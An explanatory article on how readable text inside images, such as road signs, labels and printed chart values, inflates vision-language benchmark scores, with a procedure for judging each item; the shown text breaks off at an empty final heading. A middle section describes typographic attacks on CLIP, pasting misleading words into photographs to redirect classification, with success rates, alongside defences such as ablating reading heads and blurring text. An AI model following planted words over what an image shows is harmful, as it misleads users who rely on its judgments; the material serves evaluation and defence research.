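# Text inside images as a source of error in AI evaluations: how to find it, measure it and correct for it

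## How text in a picture can answer a test question

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and answers about pictures. They treat the score as a measure of some ability, such as recognising places, interpreting charts or finding disease on a scan. Many of the pictures contain writing. If the writing gives away the answer, a model that can read will get the question right even if it lacks the ability being tested, and the score will overstate that ability.

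*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMAGEO-Bench, which tests how well models can work out where a photograph was taken. The prompt asks for an address, coordinates, a confidence from 1 to 5 and an explanation. One of the measures is city accuracy, or whether the model names the right city. In one photograph, of a motorway just north of Seattle, the correct answer is Shoreline, Washington. The city's name appears on the overhead signs, which list Exit 176 for NE 175th Street and Shoreline in half a mile, then NE 145th Street in 2 miles, Northgate Way in 3¼ and N 85th Street in 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Interstate 5 N, Shoreline" with confidence 5, and its coordinates were about 600 metres from the recorded point.

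The model's explanation lists these signs and places all the exits on Interstate 5 in the northern part of Seattle and its suburbs. It also mentions tall evergreens, typical of the Pacific Northwest, and the American style of the signs, but those clues only narrow the location to a region or a country. The explanation wrongly has the car heading north. The street numbers on the signs fall as the distances grow, and street numbers in that area rise towards the north, so the car was heading south. This mistake doesn't affect city accuracy, because Shoreline is correct.

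IMAGEO-Bench allows models to read signs, because Li and colleagues wanted to test interpretation of the whole scene, including signage, landmarks, architecture, vegetation and layout. Their prompt has a field for "text and signage". City accuracy on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise places by their look, which is a different skill. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 chains of reasoning from champion players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes, and the players' clues include soil, architecture and the shapes of licence plates. Current models rival those players at naming the location, but their success can depend heavily on reading. When Li and colleagues masked the text in their street photographs, city accuracy fell by 23 to 28 percentage points for two models.

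### The terms

An *item* is one test question with its image, its correct answer and any answer options. *In-image text* is any readable writing in the pixels of the image, such as signs, labels, captions, watermarks, overlays or subtitles. It does not include the question, which reaches the model as ordinary text. The *target skill* is the ability a benchmark's score should measure, known in test theory as the construct. A *text leak* is in-image text that lets a model answer an item without the target skill.

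The definition applies to one item at a time and depends on the target skill. The Shoreline sign is a leak if the skill is recognising a place by its appearance, but ordinary evidence if the skill is locating a photograph by any means available. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for medical exam questions with images. Its audit defines a shortcut as a signal, irrelevant to the target skill, that raises a model's chance of choosing the right option without using the image as intended. A chest tube on an X-ray may be the finding that a question asks about, or it may give away a diagnosis that the candidate should have made from the lungs.

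Text can leak the answer without stating it. In another IMAGEO-Bench photograph, the words on a building are Latvian for "facades" and "restaurant". Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred the country from the language, then used the architecture to help narrow the location to the old town of Riga. Even a single letter can be a clue if the model knows what it stands for. In a Jakarta street scene, the model cited, among other clues, a number plate beginning with B, the registration code for that metropolitan area.

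### Why nothing in the results shows it

An evaluation program compares the model's answers with the correct ones and counts the matches. When the model reads the correct answer, "Shoreline", off a sign, the program counts a match. No error appears in the log, and nothing in the results looks unusual enough to check. Wang and colleagues start their audit from the problem that a benchmark records a model's answer but not how the model reached it.

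An invented example shows how much the total can hide. Suppose that 40 of 100 items have a text leak. One model reads all 40 leaks and has enough of the target skill to solve half of the other 60, so it scores 40 + 30 = 70. A second model cannot read at all but solves 70 of the 100 items by the target skill, and it scores 70 too. More generally, if a share *ℓ* of the items leak, the model reads every leak, and it solves a share *s* of the rest by skill, then

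score = *ℓ* + (1 − *ℓ*) × *s*.

There are two unknowns on the right, so an evaluator can't work out *s* from the score alone. In the example, *s* is 50% and the score is 70%. The 20-point difference is *score inflation*, the part of a score that disappears when an evaluator removes the text leaks. Real benchmarks differ widely in how much score inflation they have. Wang and colleagues audited 7,706 medical items and judged only 65 to be at high risk from visible text.

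A model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence for or against its having used text in the picture. In the Shoreline case, the explanation names the signs, which suggests the model used them. But *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and their descriptions looked no different from those they gave of real images. If a model can write a convincing description of an X-ray it never received, its explanation can also cite the trees in a picture when the answer came from a sign.

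### Two faults that look similar

Evaluators already watch for two other ways a model can score higher without the skill being tested: some items can be answered without their image, and some test data leaks into training. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) described both. Using the word "leak" for both test data leaking into training and text leaks adds to the confusion.

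Training-data contamination means that test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) define it for an item made up of a question *x*, an image *i* and an answer *y*. Contamination is "unimodal" if *x*, or *x* together with *y*, appears in the text on which the language model trained, and "cross-modal" if *x* and *i*, with or without *y*, appear in the image-and-text training data. They retrained a small open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 1,340 test questions from the ScienceQA benchmark mixed into its training data, and accuracy on that test rose from 61.4% to about 70%. Shuffling the answer options then lowered the contaminated models' accuracy by 2 to 3 points but did not lower the clean model's, which suggests that some of the gain came from memory of the original order. In a text leak, the model can use words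 in the picture during the test even if it has never seen the item before, so fresh data prevents contamination but not text leaks. Li and colleagues included 220 private photographs that no model could have trained on. One of them shows two shopfronts with legible names and a street number, and Gemini 2.5 Pro based its answer on those details, although it chose the wrong Florida city.

The other fault is that a model can answer many items from the question alone. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the text of 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and withheld the images. The models got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about school-science diagrams, and Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of all the items as answerable without the picture. They see two main causes, which are wording or options that leave only one plausible answer, and general knowledge that makes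 the picture unnecessary. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 could answer about 17% of its questions without the image. Many of these were mathematics problems with all the numbers in the question, and in one question the abbreviation "RM", for the ringgit, was enough to infer "Malaysia". In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, on average over six benchmarks.

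*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes the usual safeguard against this second fault as a "blind" test with vision switched off, or a no-image control. This cannot find a text leak, because removing the picture also removes the writing in it. A model that easily answers "Shoreline" with the photograph has no way of knowing the answer without it, so the item appears well designed because it depends on its image. A benchmark can pass such a filter and still be full of text leaks, and the filter may even raise their share, since it removes other flawed items and keeps these. Yuan and colleagues also dropped items that twelve models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. That step would remove an item with a sign that every model can read, but it would keep one with a sign that only the better readers can make out, and on such an item the benchmark ranks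 models by how well they read.

The same changes affect the faults differently. The table assumes that the model lacks the target skill and that each item has only one fault, though a real item may have several.

| Fault | Where the answer comes from | Without the image | With only the writing covered | On a new item of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text leak | Writing in the picture | Model fails | Model fails | Model succeeds if the new picture has similar writing |
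| Training-data contamination | The item or its answer in the training data | Model may still succeed | Model usually still succeeds | Advantage disappears |
| No-image answering | Wording, options or general knowledge | Model succeeds | Model succeeds | Model succeeds if the new question has the same weakness |

One method for detecting contamination blanks out a word in a caption and asks the model to supply it, assuming that only a model that has seen the caption before will know the word. Song and colleagues point out that when the model is also shown the image, it can often get the word from the image, so the method overestimates contamination.

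### Earlier cases

Marks in images misled evaluators well before vision-language models existed. The best-known case involves the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs used to compare object-recognition programs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag in a corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors (a statistical summary of local image features). They computed heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most to each decision, and on the tagged pictures the heatmaps highlighted the tag. Cutting the tag out greatly weakened the decision for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network tested on the same data relied on the horse and rider, and removing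 the tag made almost no difference to it. Both programs nevertheless had excellent accuracy on the test set.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls the marks copyright tags and traces them to Flickr, the photo-sharing site from which the organisers had gathered the images automatically. Neither organisers nor participants noticed the tags for many years. Such classifiers are now called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count.

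Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave a more consequential example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, where they trained neural networks on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two sets combined. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The networks could tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

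Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because the networks could also identify the hospital from most individual regions of an image, probably through differences in equipment and processing.

In both cases the program had to learn the connection from its training data. The Fisher vector classifier treated the copyright tag as a pattern of pixels that went with horses in one collection, not as words. The tag would have been useless if it had appeared equally often on cars and cats. Testing on images from elsewhere, where the pattern no longer holds, can therefore expose the fault, as the Indiana X-rays did for the pneumonia networks.

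A current vision-language model can already read and interpret text in images. It needs no training on IMAGEO-Bench to connect "Northgate Way" with Seattle, and a single sign in one photograph is enough. The model often reads well enough that a separate transcript adds nothing. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) gave two Qwen3-VL models a transcript of the writing in each picture, produced by optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns writing in an image into machine-readable text. Neither model improved on 528 exam-style questions, and the paper suggests this is most likely because strong models already read much of the text directly. The old check of testing on a different dataset is therefore less useful, because new photographs from another country will also contain signs, and the model can probably read those even in another language.

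## How models read text in images, and why the words often win

Most vision-language models process text in an image through the same steps as the rest of the image, without a separate program for reading. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that share one design. In each, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model takes in those vectors alongside the question and writes the answer.

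### From pixels to an answer

The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which first cuts the image into a grid of small square patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder turns the colours of each patch into a vector and adds a record of the patch's position. At this stage a vector holds little more than edges and colours, such as one curve of an "S".

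The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a dozen or more *attention heads* run in parallel. Each head calculates how much information every vector should take from each of the others, then transfers it in those proportions. This can combine strokes from neighbouring patches into letters, and letters into words.

Many encoders also have a *summary vector*, which researchers call the class token. It belongs to no patch but gathers information from the whole image, and its final value summarizes the picture. Some systems use only this vector. Vision-language models usually pass the patch vectors to the language model, with or without the summary vector. The language model then has the vectors for a road sign in the same sequence as the vectors for the question. If the sign's vectors encode the word "Shoreline", the model can use what it has learned about that word.

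### How matching captions teaches an encoder to read

An image encoder can learn to read from captions, without being taught the alphabet. The best-studied example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained at OpenAI on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a single vector. *Contrastive training* compares every image in a batch of *N* with each of the *N* captions, then adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of the *N* true pairs become more similar and those of the *N*² − *N* false pairs become less similar.

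If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j* (the cosine of the angle between their vectors), the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

loss = −(1/(2*N*)) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) ) + log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/*τ*) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image *i* among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption *i*. The model also learns *τ*, which sets how much small differences in similarity change these probabilities.

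Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones. Suppose one image is a book cover and its caption gives the title. An encoder that can read the title can easily match the image to its caption, while one that recognises only "a book" can't tell that caption from those of the other books in the batch. Reading lowers the loss whenever it helps to find the caption, even if the encoder recognises nothing else in the picture.

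Captions like this are common. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text detector over LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion captioned web images used to train many open models. The detector found text in 54.6% of the images, and in a third of all the images at least one word of that text also appeared in the caption. Lin and colleagues then used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the similarity between image and caption before and after painting out the text. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297, which is lower than the 0.322 for images that never had text. Painting out similar areas, chosen without regard to where the text was, gave 0.326, so damage to the picture accounts for only about a quarter of the drop.

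Part of the cause is that the makers of LAION-2B used CLIP, which could already read text in images, to discard image-caption pairs with low similarity, and later models were trained on the pairs that remained. In CC12M, which was filtered without CLIP, about 6% of caption words also appear in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B.

Lin and colleagues tested whether CLIP models learn to read because captions repeat the words in images. They trained small models on different selections of 3 million image-caption pairs, then measured object recognition on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One type of model scored 20.4% after training on a random selection, and 19.3% when every image contained writing but no caption repeated it. When every caption word also appeared in the image, the score was 1.2%. Models trained on repeated words became good at matching a picture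 of a word with the word itself, but were much worse at recognising objects.

Lin and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off in BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. Pre-training on images that contain text raised its accuracy on questions that require reading from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on general questions about photographs from 71.1% to 68.9%.

### Typographic attacks

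A *typographic attack* is misleading writing placed in an image to make a model follow the words instead of the picture. The idea came from a study of CLIP's inner workings, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which found units in the image encoder that respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that it was using text to classify images, he suggested attacking it with text.

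In an example shown in The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note reading "iPod". OpenAI noted in its announcement that such an attack needs only pen and paper.

To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues pasted the same text at eight fixed places on photographs from ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful when the target class became the model's first choice. With the word "trash" added, the model classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. With "shark", it classified 62.2% as great white sharks. The best attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 7% of the pixels. The team had searched for words that worked well, so these rates don't apply to an arbitrary word. The classifier also had to pick one ImageNet class, so it couldn't answer "apple with a note on it".

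CLIP had connected writing with its meaning, so some of the successful texts worked without naming the class. "Meow" led CLIP to label the image a Siamese cat 46.5% of the time, and a row of dollar signs led it to choose piggy bank 36.4% of the time.

### The attention heads that carry the words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how words in an image reach CLIP's summary vector. They pasted the name of a wrong class onto photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and tested five open versions of CLIP. At every layer, they trained a simple classifier to recover either the object or the pasted word from the summary vector. The object became gradually easier to recover from layer to layer. The word was hard to recover in the first half of the encoder, but accuracy then rose abruptly and exceeded 99% by the last layer. The gains came from the attention steps, so the researchers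 looked for the attention heads responsible.

The researchers added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each attention head by the share of the summary vector's attention to patches, through that head, that went to patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the encoder, scored much higher than the rest. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the researchers switched heads off one at a time by setting what each head adds to the summary vector to zero. They kept a head off only if that raised accuracy on the attacked photographs, and stopped before the loss of accuracy on ordinary ones reached 1 percentage point. In the end they left off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

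Turning those heads off raised the smallest model's accuracy under attack from 46.9% to 66.8%, and the five models gained between 17 and 22 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs changed by less than a point. The largest loss on any other ordinary test was 1.7 points, on telling types of aircraft apart. Accuracy at recognising printed words fell far more, by 8 to 30 points.

Hufe and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Pasted labels cut its accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

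The heads also respond to text that was already in the photograph. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model was unusually active on some of the unaltered photographs, and when the researchers looked at these, they found watermarks and copyright tags.

A head that attends to text does not necessarily pass on its content, and the Dyslexify search also needs photographs with class labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore examined each head's output. They trained a small network to rewrite that output as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each feature, they collected the images that activate it most and calculated their average similarity to one another, which they call the *clarity score*. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because the images that activate it most are all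 pictures of cats. Product labels, book covers and watermarked photographs all activate a feature for writing but have little else in common, so that feature scores low. The method counts a head as a reading head if the average score of its features is unusually low for its layer.

Liu and colleagues also developed a second score, which measures how strongly each feature depends on the patches with text. In the last layers, the two scores largely agree on which heads read text. Scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in a small model (rank correlation 0.98) and a similar ranking in a larger model (0.79). The heads therefore respond to the appearance of writing, even when it doesn't spell anything.

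Liu and colleagues switched a head off by stopping the summary vector from taking anything from the patches through that head. They also tried a selective version, which switches a head off only when it is more active than it normally is on images without text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models. The last four columns show results on sets of images with misleading words. The Dyslexify row comes from Liu and colleagues' own run of that method.

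| Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity score, selective | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points, on the Disentangling set, which has only 171 images. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1 point on average and by 3.3 points for the largest model, though the selective version reduced that model's loss to 0.4 points. The benefit depends on finding the right heads. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen late heads lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4 to 12 points on average, and lowered accuracy under attack in three of the five models.

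### What carries over to newer models

The studies of attention heads mostly concern CLIP's summary vector. Hufe and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective for vision-language models such as LLaVA, because the language model also receives the patch vectors, which can carry information about the words.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach on three newer model families, Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, each with its own encoder. They used RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading words. Switching off the reading heads raised accuracy modestly in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL, and made no significant difference in InternVL3.5. Switching off these heads instead of randomly chosen ones mattered mainly on the hardest questions. The evidence that a few heads carry the information about words is therefore strong for CLIP but weak for current models.

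The explanation of how encoders learn to read probably carries over better. Gemma-3's encoder, SigLIP, is a later relative of CLIP and also learned by matching images with captions, so reading would have helped it too when a caption repeated words from the image. The newest commercial models are harder to judge because their makers publish little about the encoders.

### What makes text legible to a model

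Letters must span enough pixels for a model to read them. If a system shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 before passing it to the encoder, letters 40 pixels high become 10 pixels high. Sun and colleagues printed test questions on images of 1,280 by 720 pixels and reduced the resolution in steps. Most models maintained their accuracy down to half the original width and height, then dropped sharply. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adapts to resolution, lost no accuracy even at a quarter.

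Models can read text at surprisingly low resolutions. In *TIL*, Clavié and Brand (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on pages of text at resolutions from 72 to 300 pixels per inch, and it performed about equally well across that range. At 72 pixels per inch, an A4 page is 595 pixels wide and looks blurred to a person. Ten-point type has only ten pixels from the top of its tallest letters to the bottom of its lowest. An evaluator who finds a sign in a photograph hard to read shouldn't assume the model can't read it.

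Heavy blur works, at least on CLIP. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on photographs with misleading text added and blurred every area it marked. This raised one large model's accuracy from 46.7% to 79.6%, close to its 83.2% on the photographs without added text. Blurring outperformed Dyslexify on all five models and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an evaluator can also use it on a commercial system.

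The font can also affect accuracy. When Sun and colleagues varied the lettering, a handwriting-style font caused the largest losses in every model, and in the most extreme case the choice of font alone moved accuracy by 47 points. Switching to white letters on black or to a computer-terminal font hardly changed accuracy. They suggest that models are best at reading the kinds of lettering that were common in their training data.

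How well a model interprets text can depend on the script. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP responded to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish, but they found no word in a non-Latin script whose meaning it had learned. It could still recognise Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing and associate it with a region, which is a clue in a test of location. OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text, so the finding is a poor guide to current models.

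### Reading pictured text compared with typed text

A direct way to measure how well a model reads text in images is to give it the same material twice, once typed and once as an image. Clavié and Brand did this in *ReadBench* (2025), which turns the passages or answer options of existing text benchmarks into images and leaves the questions typed. Nearly all of the nine models tested did worse with images. The drop in performance was small for material shorter than a page and much larger for several pages.

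The affected questions also varied by model. More than a third of the questions caused a mismatch between the typed and pictured versions in exactly one model, and no question did so in more than seven. One model's failure to read a sign is therefore weak evidence that another will fail.

Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. In the pictured version, the image also contained the instructions.

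| Material | GPT-5.2, typed | GPT-5.2, pictured | Qwen3-VL-8B, typed | Qwen3-VL-8B, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC) | 97.7 | 95.5 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 95.8 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 30.7 |
| Wikipedia pages (SQuAD) | 97.5 | 71.7 | 95.0 | 85.5 |
| Scientific papers (QASPER) | 51.9 | 77.3 | 53.3 | 70.8 |

Both models did better on scientific papers as page images than as typed text, which Sun and colleagues put down to the many documents in the models' training data. A low score on pictured text doesn't prove that a model failed to read it, and most of the fall on maths problems had another cause. Qwen3-VL-8B showed its working on typed problems, in answers averaging 618 characters, but mostly skipped to a result on pictured ones, averaging 32 characters. The researchers trained only its language model, using worked solutions it had produced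 from the typed problems. Accuracy on the pictured problems rose to 92.7% with the encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have been passing on the numbers.

These tests also demand much more accurate reading than a text leak does. A model that misreads one digit will get a maths problem wrong, whereas a single place name on a sign can be enough to locate a photograph. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may well read better. A tool that lets a model zoom in can also help it read small writing.

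## Deciding whether the text is a leak or part of the task

Whether text in an image is a leak depends on the skill being tested, so an evaluator has to define that skill first. In test theory, this is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability.

Wang and colleagues take the central question of their medical audit from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who argued in 1995 that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. The same set of pictures can therefore be a valid test of one ability and an invalid test of another. Messick described two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may contain something irrelevant to the ability it is meant to measure, such as a stray clue that lets some people answer correctly without that ability. It may also leave out part of the ability,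 which he called *construct under-representation*.

A text leak is a failure of the first type. Deleting text that belongs to the task causes the second type, for example when someone removes the place names from a map-reading test. An evaluator who removes all text to be safe can therefore get a score as misleading as the original.

### A procedure for each item

1. Write down the target skill in one sentence, and state whether reading is part of it. "Understands charts" is too vague. "Estimates a value from the height of a bar and the scale beside it" is precise enough, and it makes clear that reading the scale counts.
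2. Take each piece of text that helps with the answer. Imagine a person who has the whole skill but can't read that piece, and ask whether this person could still answer.
3. Ask whether the text will be there when people use the model for real.
4. Keep the text, remove it, or report results with and without it separately.

If the skill being tested includes reading the text, the text should stay in the image. If it doesn't, and a person could still answer without the text, the text is a leak, and the score for that skill should come from a version without it. When such text also appears in real use, the evaluator should run the versions with and without it and report both scores. If the skill doesn't include reading the text but nobody could answer without it, the item doesn't test the skill and should not count towards the score.

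| Target skill | Text | Could the person answer without it? | Present in real use? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph by any means | Place name on a road sign | Sometimes | Yes | Keep |
| Recognising a place by its appearance | Place name on a road sign | Yes, if the scene is distinctive | Often | Remove, and report the original score separately |
| Estimating values from bars and an axis | Numbers along the axis | No | Yes | Keep |
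| Estimating values from bars and an axis | Value printed on the bar | Yes | Sometimes | Remove, and report the original score separately |
| Naming the structure that a letter marks on a scan | The letter | No | Yes, in exams | Keep |
| Finding the abnormality on a scan | A letter beside the abnormality | Yes | Not on a new patient's scan | Remove |

The last two rows apply the item-by-item rule of Wang and colleagues. An arrow on a medical image may define the task, because a question about "the structure marked by the arrow" makes no sense without it. The same arrow gives away the answer to a question that asks where the fracture is. Wang and colleagues say the same of a patient's age or sex, which may be clinically necessary in one question and a shortcut in another. They therefore treat automatic flags as candidates for review, not as faults. A blanket rule such as "delete every image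 with a label" would remove good items along with bad ones.

The answer to the third question doesn't override the answer to the second. The metal tokens that helped Zech and colleagues' networks tell hospitals apart also appear on X-rays in real use, but they are not a sign of pneumonia. A model that relies on such a clue can get a score that doesn't carry over to another hospital.

An evaluator who only imagines how a specialist would do without the text can easily overestimate what the specialist would see. A few real specialists can check this guess by trying the items with the text covered. If none of them can answer an item, its text was probably necessary, and the evaluator needs to change either the item or the description of the skill.

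### Two positions on geolocation

Suppose a researcher wants to know how easily a stranger could work out where someone took a holiday photograph. The stranger would use every clue in the picture, and street names, shopfronts and number plates are among the best. A test of this privacy risk should leave them visible, because covering them would understate the risk. IMAGEO-Bench suits this purpose because it lets models read signs.

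On that view, the photographs should contain text about as often as the ones people share, because a set of high-street pictures would overstate the risk to someone who mostly posts pictures of a garden. A version with the text covered can be useful here too, because anyone who blurs a street sign before posting a picture will want to know how much the rest of the scene reveals.

A different researcher may want to show that a model can infer a location from vegetation, architecture and road design. A place name lets the model skip that inference, so the images in this test should not contain one. Li and colleagues found that city accuracy fell after they masked text. That fall is score inflation if the claim is about visual inference, but if the claim is about privacy, it measures how much of the risk comes from signs.

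A researcher studying visual inference still has to decide what counts as text. A number plate's colour and shape are visual clues, while its registration letters are text. The look of a script is also a visual clue, which the person imagined in the second step could still use. Masking the words also hides the look of the script, so a masked score may slightly understate visual skill.

### What printed values change in a chart

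Many bar charts print each value on its bar. To answer a question such as "What was the figure for 2010?", the model then has to find the right bar and copy the number. Without printed values, it has to follow the top of the bar across to the axis and estimate a position between two marks. Printed values are legitimate content that a sensible reader would use, but their presence determines which of these two skills the question tests.

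ChartQA, a standard benchmark, has 2,500 test questions about charts from four sources. *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of these charts print numbers directly on the bars, lines or slices, which reduces the need for visual reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA and 55.8% on the new benchmark, ChartQAPro. But the difference doesn't measure the effect of printed values, because ChartQAPro also added dashboards, infographics and questions with no answer. Measuring that effect requires testing models on the same charts with and without the numbers.

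Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension*, made such a comparison by redrawing ChartQA's test charts from their data without the printed values. They redrew 1,340 charts and left out 169 for lack of data. Without the printed values, the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 52.0% to 38.5% and that of OpenAI's GPT-4V fell from 57.5% to 20.5%, which reversed the two models' ranking.

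The redrawn set has 2,192 questions, 308 fewer than the original, but the missing questions can't explain the fall. Even if both models had answered all 308 correctly, they would have scored about 45% and 52% on the rest with the values printed. Refusals are a more serious complication, because GPT-4V often declined to answer when it found no printed value, and a refusal counts as an error whether or not the model could have made a good estimate. Islam and colleagues also found that both models did better when the top of a bar lined up with a labelled mark on the axis, where they could still copy a number.

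### The graphical-perception study

*Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and better controlled comparison. It uses 1,000 small data tables, each with at most five data points and each drawn in 14 ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one question about each table for each of ten tasks, such as retrieving a value, finding the largest value or putting the values in order. This gave 140,000 chart-question pairs for each model.

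GPT-4o also marked the answers, using a text version of the data table. It accepted values within 5% of the correct one. The researchers checked its marks on 200 questions for each of the four main models and agreed with 99% of them. They also asked 27 college-level participants to answer a tenth of the questions. Each participant saw any given table in only one form, so nobody could reuse an answer from another version.

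The table gives accuracy in per cent for bar charts with and without printed values, and for a picture of the data table alone.

| | Picture of the table | Bars with printed values | Bars without |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.4 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.2 | 85.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 85.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0 | 77.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 81.2 | 68.0 | 59.1 |
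| InternVL2 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 45.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.6 | 52.2 | 32.4 |
| ChartAssistant | 28.5 | 36.6 | 33.9 |

We can use the human scores to answer the second question of the procedure. People lost only about 2 points without the printed values, so someone who can read a chart doesn't need them, and the 5% margin was fair. GPT-4o lost almost 32 points on the same kind of chart. If a benchmark is supposed to test estimation from bars, most of those points were score inflation from the printed values.

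Printed values also hid a difference between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were less than a point apart on charts with printed values, but Claude was ahead by 15 points when the values were removed. The first comparison would have been almost no help to someone choosing a model to extract data from unlabelled charts.

Five of the seven models did better on the picture of the table than on any chart. A chart with printed values shows the same numbers scattered among its bars, so a model may score well on it by reading the numbers and mostly ignoring the bars.

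The effect varied greatly with the type of question. GPT-4o's accuracy on bar charts fell from 77.6% to 21.0% when it had to calculate something from several values, and from 90.6% to 46.8% when it had to give the range. Accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 75.1% when it had to say whether two quantities were related, which the overall shape of the chart often makes clear. Printed values matter most for questions that need exact numbers, so an evaluator can apply the procedure separately to each type of question in a benchmark.

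To find out where InternVL2 went wrong on bare charts, Zhang and colleagues divided each chart in 100 pairs of bar charts into 144 regions, then covered one region at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. The model depended on the right regions in 92 of the charts with printed values and gave the correct value for 79 of those. It did so in 86 of the bare charts, but gave the correct value for 52 of those. In most of its failures on bare charts, the model used the relevant bar and part of the axis but misjudged the value.

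### When removing the numbers helped

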